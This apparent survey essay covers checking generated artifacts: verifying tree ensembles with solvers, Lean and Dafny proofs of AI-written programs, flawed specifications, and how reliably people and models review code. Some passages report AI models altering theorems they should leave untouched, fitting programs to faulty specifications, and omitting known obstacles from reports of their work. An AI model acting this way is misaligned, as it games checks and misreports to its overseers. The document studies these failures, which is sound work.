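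Together, the three constraints reduced accuracy from 82.5% to 69.3%, and the new model still broke three other rules. One was that sites with groundwater deeper than five metres should not count as at risk. None of Kumar's 33 models was more than 80% accurate and followed all the rules. The solver can show that a model breaks a rule, but engineers have to decide whether enforcing the rule is worth the loss of accuracy. Some of Kumar's thresholds were also specific to Christchurch.

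According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulation in credit scoring and insurance pricing similarly requires that a risk score not fall when a risk factor rises.

### Why ensembles are harder than trees

Another common question is how small a change would flip a decision. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, show that a computer can answer it for one tree in time proportional to the tree's size. It measures the distance from the case *x* to the box of every leaf ℓ that gives a different answer, and takes the smallest:

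$$r^* = \min_{\ell\,:\,v_\ell \neq f(x)}\ \max_j\ \text{dist}(x_j, B_{\ell j})$$

Here *v*ₗ is the leaf's answer and *B*ₗⱼ is its range for feature *j*. The distance to a box is the largest change needed in any one feature. In the toy income tree, a 28-year-old graduate who works 45 hours a week is two years away from HIGH.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that even finding an input with a positive score is NP-complete for tree ensembles. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an ensemble. Suppose the puzzle has 13 requirements. Each lists three conditions, such as "A is true" or "B is false", and is met if at least one of them holds. Each requirement becomes a small tree that outputs 1 if the input meets it and −13 if not, and the score is the sum of these outputs. Meeting all 13 requirements gives a score of 13, but missing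 even one gives at most 12 − 13 = −1. Finding an input with a positive score therefore solves the puzzle, and no known method does that quickly for every large puzzle.

Even an ensemble of trees with one test each can be hard to check. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies whether changing a chosen feature, such as sex, can ever flip a decision. In its proof, most of the trees add either a fixed whole number or nothing to a total. The last tree adds −*k* − 0.5 or −*k* + 0.5, depending on the chosen feature. That feature changes the decision only if the other trees add up to exactly *k*, so checking this means finding numbers from a list that add up to a given total, which is another NP-hard problem. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) had already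 shown that the question is hard for deeper trees.

Trees with one test each together form a scoring system. It may therefore be hard, even for a computer, to tell whether a particular line on a scorecard with a hundred differently weighted lines ever affects a decision.

### Exact answers and bounds

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many real ensembles are easier. Kantchelian and colleagues find exact answers with integer programming. They give each test and each leaf a variable, then add constraints so that exactly one leaf per tree is active. Other constraints keep the tests consistent, so that an income under 40 also counts as under 50. A standard solver then finds the smallest change to the input that flips the decision.

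Chen and colleagues use the fact that if every two boxes in a group overlap, the whole group has a region in common. A program can therefore build possible combinations of leaves by checking pairs. For large ensembles, it combines the trees in small groups, finds the highest score each group can give and adds these maximums. If the total is below zero, no change within the chosen distance can produce a positive score. If it is above zero, the result is inconclusive, because different groups may need different inputs to reach their maximums.

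*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) presents VoTE, a tool for safety-critical systems that goes through every possible combination of paths through the trees. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) describes a version that starts with rough bounds and examines smaller regions only where those bounds are inconclusive. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduces Veritas, which extends the most promising combination one tree at a time. If Veritas runs out of time, it still returns the best score it has found and an upper limit on all possible scores.

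| Method | Question | Largest models | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoTE, 2019 | Does a change of up to 5% flip any of 3,000 test cases? | 25 trees, depth 20 | Up to 15 hours |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | How far can this image change safely? | 200 trees | 12.6 s an image, against about 10 minutes with integer programming |
| Veritas, 2020 | What is the highest score under given conditions? | 500 trees, depth 8 | 30 s limit, sometimes with only bounds |
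| Varshney and colleagues, 2026 | Can chosen features flip a decision? | 800 trees, depth 8 | About a tenth of the time of earlier methods |

These results come from different questions and computers, so they can't be compared directly. They show that solvers can now check ensembles with hundreds of trees, far more than anyone could read. The checks also reveal problems that don't show up in accuracy scores. VoTE's most accurate random forest classified 94.5% of test cases correctly, but its answer was safe from input changes of up to 5% in only 29.6% of them.

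The chess forests of Poesia and Sampaio are much harder to verify, with 500 trees up to 50 levels deep. They also test the outputs of Python functions, while these tools are built for tests that compare an input with a threshold. A solver could treat the function outputs as inputs, but it might then report a counterexample with a combination of outputs that no chess position can produce.

Ordinary tables have a milder form of this problem. A solver may find a flaw that affects only a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Varshney and colleagues therefore direct the search towards combinations of values that are common in the training data, or exclude boxes that contain no training cases. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) estimate how many regions have a flaw instead of finding just one. Their tests used 10 to 100 trees. In the lender's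 model, income has too much effect in two of the four regions if the lender objects only to changes of more than 2 points. A count of regions doesn't show how many people are affected, since some regions may be empty.

### A guaranteed reason for one decision

Izza and colleagues found that paths in decision trees often contain conditions the decision didn't need. A computer can remove them with a simple procedure. It starts with all of a person's features and goes through them one at a time, letting each take any value and checking whether the person could now reach a leaf with a different answer. If so, it keeps the feature; otherwise it drops it permanently.

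The procedure finds a reason quickly, but not always the shortest one, because the result can depend on the order in which it frees the features. The toy income tree classifies a 28-year-old without a degree who works 45 hours a week as LOW. If the procedure frees age first, it keeps degree and hours, because the tree classifies nobody without a degree as HIGH at 45 hours. If it frees degree and hours first, it keeps only age, because the tree classifies nobody under 30 as HIGH. Both reasons are correct and neither contains an unnecessary condition, but the second is half as long.

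The same procedure works for ensembles, but every step needs a solver. Krishna Kumar used it on the earthquake model and compared the results with SHAP, the feature-scoring method mentioned earlier. SHAP doesn't check whether a prediction is acceptable. For one data point with groundwater 5.65 metres deep, the model gave a 91% chance of sliding, which broke Kumar's groundwater rule. SHAP ranked groundwater as the least important of the four features, so an engineer using only SHAP would have had little reason to question the prediction.

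Someone rejected by a model may mainly want to know how to change the decision. *CERBO* (2026) certifies actions that would reverse a rejection, and its certifier can audit any tree ensemble already in use.

### Which models are easiest to question?

Barceló and colleagues call one type of model strictly more interpretable than another for a given question if answering that question belongs to an easier class of computational problems for the first type. The ranking of two types can therefore change from one question to the next.

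Bassan and colleagues show that combining trees removes much of their advantage by this standard. Some kinds of explanation for an ensemble of trees would probably remain hard to compute even if a computer could solve any NP-complete problem instantly.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof that finding the smallest change that flips a decision is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, as it is for tree ensembles. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that, for neural networks in general, checking whether a score always rises with a risk factor is as hard as checking robustness. An ensemble of readable trees is therefore not necessarily easier to verify than a neural network. A single tree is much easier to verify. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe an experiment in which researchers extracted a decision tree from a neural network that played Pong, then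 verified the tree's properties within seconds.

Proving things about a rule list can be as easy as proving them about a tree. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a list whose rules each test one feature is a one-sided tree with one leaf per rule. This guarantee is lost when rules test more than one feature, which is why Marques-Silva and Ignatiev could prove that some questions about rule lists are NP-complete.

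### Questions nobody thought to ask

A solver checks only the claims someone gives it. The pneumonia model described earlier predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and a doctor could notice this rule while reading the model for some other purpose. A solver would have found it only if someone had asked whether asthma ever lowers the predicted risk. A hospital could check every known risk factor this way, but it would first need a complete list of them and whether each should raise or lower the risk.

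Software can also search for behaviour that is suspicious in almost any model. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for places where the output briefly jumps and then returns. For example, a university might reject applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. For three inputs *x*⁻, *x* and *x*⁺ that differ only in one increasing feature, with the output at *x* above or below both others, they measure how abrupt the jump is:

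$$\frac{\min\{|f(x)-f(x^-)|,\ |f(x)-f(x^+)|\}}{x^+ - x^-}$$

A high value means the output changes a lot within a narrow range. The tool found glitches in almost every model tested, and it could usually handle up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 within about an hour and a half. In a breast-cancer model, the predicted chance of malignancy fell sharply and then rose again as cells became slightly more deformed. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

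This search needs no medical knowledge, but it finds only one kind of fault. It would miss the asthma rule, because asthma is a yes-or-no feature, with no middle value at which the output could jump.

*On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a broader search for the inputs where a model differs most from a trusted reference model. If both are trees, a computer only has to compare pairs of overlapping leaves. A tree with 1,000 leaves and a clinical guideline with 20 form at most 20,000 pairs. If the guideline treats asthma as dangerous, the search could reveal the pneumonia model's mistake even if nobody thought to check asthma. But if the guideline contains the same mistake, the search will miss it because the two models will agree.

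## Can a proof replace reading a generated program?

Solvers can check a tree ensemble because each leaf gives one answer for a box of inputs. Programs contain loops and changing values, so a computer usually can't list everything they might do, but it can still check a proof that a program behaves correctly on every input. If people could rely on such a proof, they might not have to spend weeks reading the 50,000 lines it covers.

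### The sorting program that returns nothing

Formal verification takes a specification, a program, a proof that the program meets the specification, and a checker that confirms each step of the proof. Suppose a language model writes a program that sorts a list *x* into a list *y*. An obvious specification is that *y* is in order:

$$\forall\, i<j:\quad y_i \le y_j$$

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order. The obvious repairs still allow wrong answers:

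| Specification | Wrong answer it allows for [3, 1, 2] |
|---|---|
| In order | [ ] |
| In order and as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, as long as the input, and using only values from the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| In order, with every value appearing as often as in the input | None |

The last version requires that the output rearrange the input:

$$\forall v:\quad \text{count}(v, y) = \text{count}(v, x)$$

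This specifies the correct answer but doesn't limit how long the program may take. A program that tries every order until it finds the right one also meets the specification, but 20 items have about 2.4 quintillion orders. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a similar problem with programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. An AI agent proved its programs correct for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty problems. After translation to Python, only 6 of the 52 passed the original tests, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. The translation may have slowed some of them.

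### One argument for four billion inputs

Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give an example of a complete proof. The program reverses the digits of a 32-bit whole number, and must return 0 if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. Its loop moves the last digit of `cur` to the end of `res`:

| | `cur` | `res` |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 472 | 0 |
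| After one pass | 47 | 2 |
| After two | 4 | 27 |
| After three | 0 | 274 |

The proof depends on an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here the invariant is that moving the remaining digits of `cur` onto `res` would give the right answer. This is true at the start, when all the digits are in `cur`. Each pass moves exactly one digit, so if the invariant was true before the pass, it is true afterwards. When the loop ends, `cur` has no digits left, so `res` is the right answer. The argument doesn't depend on the number 472, and with extra steps for negative numbers and oversized results it covers all 4.3 billion inputs. The full proof is about 150 lines of Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote it in about two minutes.

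A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof, so the AI that found the proof doesn't have to be reliable as long as the kernel is sound. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, says such a kernel is a few thousand lines long, short enough for people to audit completely. The Lean project (2026) also lists independently written kernels, and a disagreement between two kernels can expose a bug in one of them.

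Somebody still has to check that the AI proved the right theorem. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found in one set of experiments that the model Kimi K2.5 often edited text it was supposed to leave alone, for example by adding an assumption to the theorem. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that guards against this. It rebuilds the user's original theorem in a fresh project, confirms that the submitted one matches, rejects gaps in the proof and replays the rest in Lean's kernel. It also rejects any axioms (claims that Lean accepts without proof) beyond Lean's three standard ones. Restricting axioms can lower an agent's score. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), one agent solved 100 tasks under a benchmark's own rules, but only 89 without using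 disallowed axioms.

### Proof writing since 2025

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write a program and its proof from a formal specification. The models succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and 82% in Dafny.

Other benchmarks from that time were harder. In *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2026), the best model proved 4.9% of the given programs correct with one attempt at each. *AlgoVeri* (2026) requires both programs and proofs for classical algorithms, and *VeriContest* (2026) uses competitive-programming problems in Rust. By late 2026, agents had solved almost all of these tasks:

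| Benchmark | What the AI writes | Early best result | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Proof | 4.9% | 188 of 189 |
| AlgoVeri, in Lean | Program and proof | 11.7% | 77 of 77 |
| NTP4VC | Proof of claims from existing verification projects | 3.0% | 585 of 600 |
| VeriContest | Proof | 13.8% | All 1,007 programs |

Ganguly and colleagues obtained the first three recent results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model with no special training for proofs. Serbanuta and colleagues obtained the fourth with Claude Opus 5.5, at a median of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes per theorem. The early and late figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer agents could revise a proof many times with feedback from Lean, as they would in normal use.

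The largest example is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, which AI agents wrote and proved with little human guidance. The main theorem states that decompressing compressed data returns the original:

```
decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

The theorem applies at every compression level to data under one gibibyte. According to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2026), its proof takes 32,000 lines. The theorem alone does not guarantee that data gets smaller, since it would also be true of two functions that return their input unchanged. De Moura reports that the Lean version also passed zlib's existing tests.

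AI has also produced machine-checked proofs in mathematics. Ganguly and colleagues cite a study in which an agent resolved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős. A simple loop, in which a model wrote proofs and Lean checked them, matched this result but cost more on the hardest problems. De Moura reports that one mathematician and an AI agent took three weeks to write a complete 25,000-line Lean proof of the Prime Number Theorem, a known result about how common primes are. The previous machine-checked proof had taken dozens of people more than a year.

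### Why people might stop reading the code

Until recently, proving things about large programs took an enormous amount of work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to prove correct. Kleppmann expects AI to make such proofs take little work. A language model may produce false steps, but the proof checker will reject them and the model can try again. People could then use generated code without reading it, just as programmers do with the machine code that a compiler produces.

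De Moura, the chief architect of Lean, adds that code review often fails anyway. The Heartbleed bug, which exposed private data from millions of users, survived two years of review. An attacker can study a set of tests and add a fault that they miss, whereas a proof covers every input. Proofs about separate parts of a program can also be combined, which would catch the dosing error described earlier as long as both functions' specifications state the unit.

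Kleppmann's comparison with compilers also shows what people would still have to read. Programmers can ignore machine code because they have the source code, which states what the program should do. For a proved program, the specification has that role. The sizes for seL4 in 2009 show how long one can be:

| Part of seL4 | Lines |
|---|---|
| Main specification | about 4,900 |
| Program, in C | 8,700 |
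| Proof | 200,000 |

*seL4* (Klein and colleagues, 2009) gives the size of the specification, and Kleppmann gives the sizes of the program and the proof. Nobody needs to read the proof, which is 23 times as long as the program. But the specification is more than half as long as the program, and it is written in a logical language that few programmers know. For zlib, a reader can read a theorem of a few lines instead of the whole library.

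### An objection from 1979

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised the best-known objection to program proofs in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading it, discussing it and using it in other work. They thought nobody would do this with proofs about programs, which would be too long and dull, and that people would therefore have little reason to believe such proofs.

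Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, replied that a theorem either follows from its axioms or doesn't, whatever a community thinks of it. Edsger Dijkstra had dismissed an earlier version of De Millo and colleagues' argument as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Small proof checkers have since resolved much of the objection, because they check dull steps as thoroughly as interesting ones. But a checker can't determine whether a specification describes what people wanted. That still requires the process De Millo and colleagues described, applied to specifications.

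### Half the specifications were wrong

Even specialists often write faulty specifications. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks, each with a human-written specification in Lean. Sosso and colleagues had AI agents examine the specifications and found arguable errors in 80. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

Fifteen of the specifications used "and" instead of "if … then". Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list. A correct specification might read "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest number". With "and", it becomes "the list isn't empty, and the result is its largest number". No program can meet that version, because it is false for an empty list whatever the program returns.

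Other specifications were too weak or described a different task. An attempted proof doesn't always expose such errors, because an AI that can see a faulty specification can write a program to fit it. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 34 of the flawed tasks. The original paper on CLEVER reported complete success on only one of 161 tasks. When Sosso and colleagues let agents write their own specifications and prove programs against them, the best agent succeeded on 96.2% of the 157 feasible tasks. This figure relies on the agents' judgement that their specifications were valid.

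A specification can also be almost empty. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method for generating verified programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the generated programs on one set of simple tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be. Dafny had still checked other things, such as whether the programs would finish. The example in the method's prompt did not state what the result should be either, which probably explains why the model left it out.

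Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its fully proved programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% failed on another. This can happen when the specification is too weak. For example, if a specification for finding the largest number in a list requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] meets it. Some failures may have other causes, such as faults in the tests or in the translation from Dafny.

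### Can programmers spot a wrong specification?

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge assertions, the smallest kind of specification. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition holds. The 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, each saw ten Python functions, each with a description and an assertion about its result. They judged whether the assertion was correct, assuming that the function was. The functions came from a set of 26, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion from a language model.

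Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, whether or not their answers were right. Neither programming experience nor experience of writing assertions predicted accuracy.

The largest gap was for a function that returns the values two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. This was the incorrect assertion:

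```
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The incorrect assertion keeps every value in the first list that is also in the second, including duplicates. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of those who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function.

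These results make a reader's approval weak evidence. Suppose 10% of a model's assertions are wrong. If people accept 51% of the wrong ones and 74% of the correct ones, the share of accepted assertions that are wrong is

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.51}{0.10\times 0.51 + 0.90\times 0.74} \approx 7\%$$

Review has removed less than a third of the original risk.

Kaufman and colleagues expected explanations to help, so they also showed some participants a comment in plain English. The comments did not help overall, even when they matched the assertion exactly. When comments left out part of the assertion, people were right 54% of the time, and their odds of a correct answer were 42% lower than with exact comments. They were also more confident than people who saw no comment, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99.

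Ten more programmers then thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They did best when they could compare the assertion with the description clause by clause. When they judged an assertion wrong, they had usually worked through an example that broke it, mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. In 12 of the 50 judgements they relied at least partly on intuition, and 7 of those 12 were wrong.

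The assertions came from older models and concerned single functions, so the exact percentages may not apply to current tools. But the readers had only one short assertion to check, with the code and its description in front of them. An auditor with 4,900 lines of specification would have a much harder task.

### Trying a specification out

People can also test a specification before they rely on it. For most problems, VeriContest has one set of cases with correct results and another with deliberately altered results. A good specification accepts the first set and rejects the second, just as trying [ ] and [1, 1, 1] exposed the faulty sorting specifications. Vempaty and colleagues applied such checks to 1,316 generated programs that they had already proved and that had passed their tests. Only 41% passed all the checks on the specification, program and proof. Many working programs with valid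 proofs therefore seem to have inadequate specifications.

Another method is to have a second model write its own specification from the same description, then try to prove the two specifications equivalent. Sosso and colleagues found that such comparisons exposed more faulty specifications than attempts to prove programs correct did. The comparisons also exposed ambiguous descriptions. For example, one CLEVER task required dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but left unclear whether a single-digit month was acceptable.

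De Moura suggests using a simple, slow program as the specification, such as one that sorts a list by trying every order. A language model then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same answer. Programmers can run the slow version on small examples, which suits them better than reading logical formulas. They may still overlook a case that neither program handles properly.

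### The bug was in Lean

A proof also depends on things outside the program. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that logic can establish facts about an abstract program but can't guarantee what a physical machine will do. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives a practical example from the zlib project, in which a Claude agent tried to break the Lean code with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found two bugs outside it.

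One bug was in the part of the library that opens archive files, and nobody had proved anything about that part. If a 156-byte file was labelled as containing several exabytes of data, the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash.

The other bug was in the runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program needs to run. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then tries to read a huge amount of data into 23 bytes of memory and can overwrite whatever comes next. Every version of Lean 4 had this bug, and no proof about zlib could have revealed it, because those proofs assume that the runtime works.

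The post compares this with CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. An earlier study found no bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation steps but did find some in an unproved part. Both cases are good evidence that proofs prevent errors in the parts they cover. They also show that an auditor needs a list of everything a proof assumes, much as NASA needed to know whether Toyota's memory protection existed.

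A proof about a translated program may apply to the original only if the translation is faithful. Serbanuta and colleagues proved theorems about Lean versions of Rust programs. To check the translation, they ran 105 of the programs in both forms on a total of 19,555 test cases, and the outputs always matched. Confidence that the theorems hold for the Rust programs therefore depends partly on testing.

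### When proof has to take over

No experiment has found a program length at which people should switch from reading to proof. Participants in Oertel's experiment missed a third of the errors even in a single unfamiliar method. That miss rate may be acceptable for a script that formats a weekly report, but it isn't for a program that controls an infusion pump, even if the program has only 200 lines.

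Interactions between a program's parts can make it too hard to check by reading before its length does. A person can check a long table of independent facts a few lines at a time, but no reader could consider every combination of running and stopped tasks in Toyota's throttle software. A program needs a proof once its safety depends on more combinations than people can work through or test.

Replacing reading with a proof is practical only if the specification is much easier to check than the program. Sorting, compression and file parsing are good candidates. For the seL4 microkernel, a proof ensures that the program and specification agree on every input, but it doesn't spare people much reading.

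Many programs have a short specification for only part of what they do. In a program that recommends drug doses, nobody can specify the best dose for every patient, but a maximum dose is easy to state. A proof can guarantee that the program never exceeds that maximum, but doctors have to judge the doses it recommends within that limit by reading the rules and tracking how patients do.

The gap is even larger for a program that recognises cats in photographs. It should answer yes exactly when a photograph shows a cat, but nobody knows how to define "shows a cat" in terms of pixels. People could prove that the program always finishes, that it answers yes or no, and that tiny changes to a particular photograph don't alter its answer, but all three would also be true of a program that always answers no.

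For the rest, people have to test it on photographs that they have labelled themselves. If the program gets all *n* randomly chosen photographs right, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

With 10,000 photographs, that is 0.03%. The figure applies only to photographs of the same kind, so it may not hold for photographs from a new camera or ones altered to fool the program.

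Max Tegmark, who worked on the vericoding benchmark, conjectures in *Provably Safe AI* that as neural networks become more intelligent, people will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into provable code. For code that recognizes cats, a proof would still need something to compare the code with. If only the original network is available for that comparison, a perfect proof would guarantee that the code behaves the same way as the network, including its mistakes.

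## Can a language model's explanation stand in for reading?

Where nobody can write a complete specification, a language model can still explain in plain English what a program does. The explanation may take a minute instead of the six weeks a person would need to read 50,000 lines. But relying on it may bring back the problem that the program was meant to solve:

1. People wanted a generated artifact so that they wouldn't have to trust a model they can't inspect.
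2. The artifact has grown too long for anyone to read.
3. A language model therefore reads the artifact and explains it.
4. People can't tell whether the explanation is right without reading the artifact.
5. They are therefore trusting a model they can't inspect after all.

Having a language model explain a program isn't quite as bad as the practice Rudin objected to, in which a simple model explains a black box. Someone who doubts a sentence about the program can check the lines it describes, but a neural network has no such lines. The program also runs without the language model, so a false explanation doesn't change its decisions. The explanation can still do harm if, for example, a hospital starts using a dosing program because of a falsely reassuring summary.

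### Comments, summaries, answers and reviews

The model that writes a program can also write comments on it. The comments describe what the program was meant to do, so they may repeat the model's mistakes. A comment saying that `average_overdue` returns the average overdue payment would match the function's name, and both would be wrong.

A comment can also mislead people by leaving something out. Kaufman and colleagues describe an assertion that a list is sorted, has no duplicates and contains only values found in two other lists. One comment on it doesn't mention duplicates. Everything in the comment is true, so a reader who checks it phrase by phrase will find no error. In their experiment, comments didn't make programmers better at judging assertions, and even exact comments added about 20 seconds to each judgement.

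Coding agents' reports on their own work can have the same fault. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI says the new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, this happened in two tests, with obstacles such as a missing file, and adding instructions to its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced the omissions. Suppose an agent can't find the file of drug interactions and writes a dosing program without it. Its report could describe every rule correctly without telling the doctor that the program ignores interactions.

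A summary by a second model avoids relying on the author's account, but that model may be too generous. Kumar and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR observed that language-model agents tended to "present an overly charitable picture" of other agents' reasoning and deception. The investigators also worked with agents to write simple text-matching rules for sorting messages. A person can read and rerun those rules, which isn't possible with an agent's impression of the messages.

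An answer to a question covers less than a summary. A lender can ask whether a program ever uses marital status, but the model has to find every relevant line, and the answer won't cover problems the lender didn't ask about. Models may also get worse as they read more. When Kumar and colleagues gave their rule-writing model 200 or 400 data rows instead of 100, its rules made slightly more errors. They suspect it became worse at estimating statistics from longer samples. This result comes from one inexpensive model reading data rather than code, but it is a reason to have a model search or run a program instead of answering from memory of a long text.

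Automated review looks for faults in a program rather than describing it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring language-model errors, people preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The model also reported faults that did not exist. People working with it found about as many real faults as the model did alone, and reported fewer false ones. More recently, AI agents reported errors in the specifications of the CLEVER benchmark, and its creators accepted every one. This shows that the reports were reliable, but not how many errors the agents missed.

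### When models mark each other's work

A second model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the model that wrote a program misses 10% of its faults, and the reviewing model also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1% of the faults. If the reviewer misses half of the faults that the first model missed, both miss 5%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 language models for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The questions weren't about explaining code, so the figure may not apply to that task, but the results are a reason not to assume that model reviewers from two companies are independent.

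A model may also be worse at correcting its own work than someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui gave 14 models identical errors, either in a user's text or in what appeared to be their own earlier answer. Models that could correct the user's error often failed to correct the same error in their own answer, with an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%. Most of these models had no special training in reasoning, and adding the word "Wait" removed most of the blind spot. A newer model might do much better, but these results favour having a fresh model review the code without seeing the conversation in which the first model wrote it.

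Models can also give high scores to wrong explanations. Muggleton and colleagues found this in September 2025 while preparing an experiment on teaching. Three language models scored explanations of a learned strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. Human experts checked the top-scoring quarter of the explanations for one part of the strategy and found that several did not account for the structure of the circuit, which the researchers called a critical error.

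### Explanations that did not teach

The experiment tested whether a language model's explanations could meet Michie's ultra-strong standard. In earlier experiments, researchers had turned learned rules into English with templates they wrote by hand for each task. Muggleton and colleagues wanted language models to do this automatically.

The strategy was for choosing the first test on a circuit with one faulty gate. A good test splits the possible locations of the fault as evenly as possible, so that either result rules out about half of them. If the smaller group contains a share *p* of the locations, the test is worth

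$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With eight possible locations, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, and one that splits them one and seven gives 0.54. The researchers scaled people's scores so that the best test available in each problem scored 1.

A rule-learning program called Hopper learned five logical definitions, each from a single circuit. Two language models trained on code described the definitions in English, a third model combined the descriptions, and the three judges scored the resulting explanations. The experts then chose explanations that were technically correct, so the people in the experiment never saw the faulty ones.

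The researchers recruited 150 people online and analysed results from 144 of them:

| Group | People | Help during training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught | 40 | Feedback on their answers |
| Model's explanations | 62 | Feedback with highlighted diagrams, and the chosen explanations |
| Experts' explanations | 42 | Feedback with highlighted diagrams, and short explanations by experts |

Everyone then answered 15 questions, five each about circuits, clogged water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three. The groups' scores didn't differ significantly on circuits (*p* = 0.32), pipes (*p* = 0.85) or lists (*p* = 0.41). A small benefit could have gone undetected in groups of this size, but the model's explanations had no clear advantage over practice alone.

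The judges' scores did not predict this. The judges rated the model's explanations above the handwritten templates from earlier experiments, although some of those templates had helped people learn. They gave higher scores for detail and context, but Muggleton and colleagues suspect that the explanations were too long for the task.

An exploratory analysis supports this suspicion. Among the 56 people who did well on their first question, those who had the experts' explanations scored much higher on circuits than those who taught themselves (*p* = 0.046) or had the model's explanations (*p* = 0.038). The experts' explanations were brief and focused on the main rule. But the researchers chose this subgroup after finding no overall effect, so the result needs to be replicated.

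The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might write better explanations. The experiment also tested what people could do after studying an explanation, whereas an auditor can keep one open next to the code. Either way, an auditor can't assume that a summary is helpful just because another model gave it a high score.

### Checking one claim

The most direct reply to the circular argument is to reject step 4. A reader may be able to check one claim without reading the whole program. The claim "the decisions are fair" gives them little to check, but they can check "line 812 refuses anyone under 21" in a minute, plus the time it takes to confirm that nothing earlier in the program changes the applicant's age.

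Short claims can still be hard to judge. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers who could see the whole function accepted half of the incorrect assertions. People who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who accepted it. The odds of a correct judgement were about twice as high for assertions that checked a value's type or an arithmetic equality, and about 30% lower for those with an "if … then" condition. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest asking a model for several plain claims instead of one with many conditions.

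A computer can do much of the checking if someone turns the claim into code. Take this sentence about a small function:

> It returns True if any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold, and False otherwise.

Kaufman and colleagues print a check that a language model wrote for this function. An equivalent version, where `ret` is the function's answer, looks like this:

```
if ret:
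    assert any(abs(a - b) < threshold
               for a in numbers for b in numbers if a != b)
```

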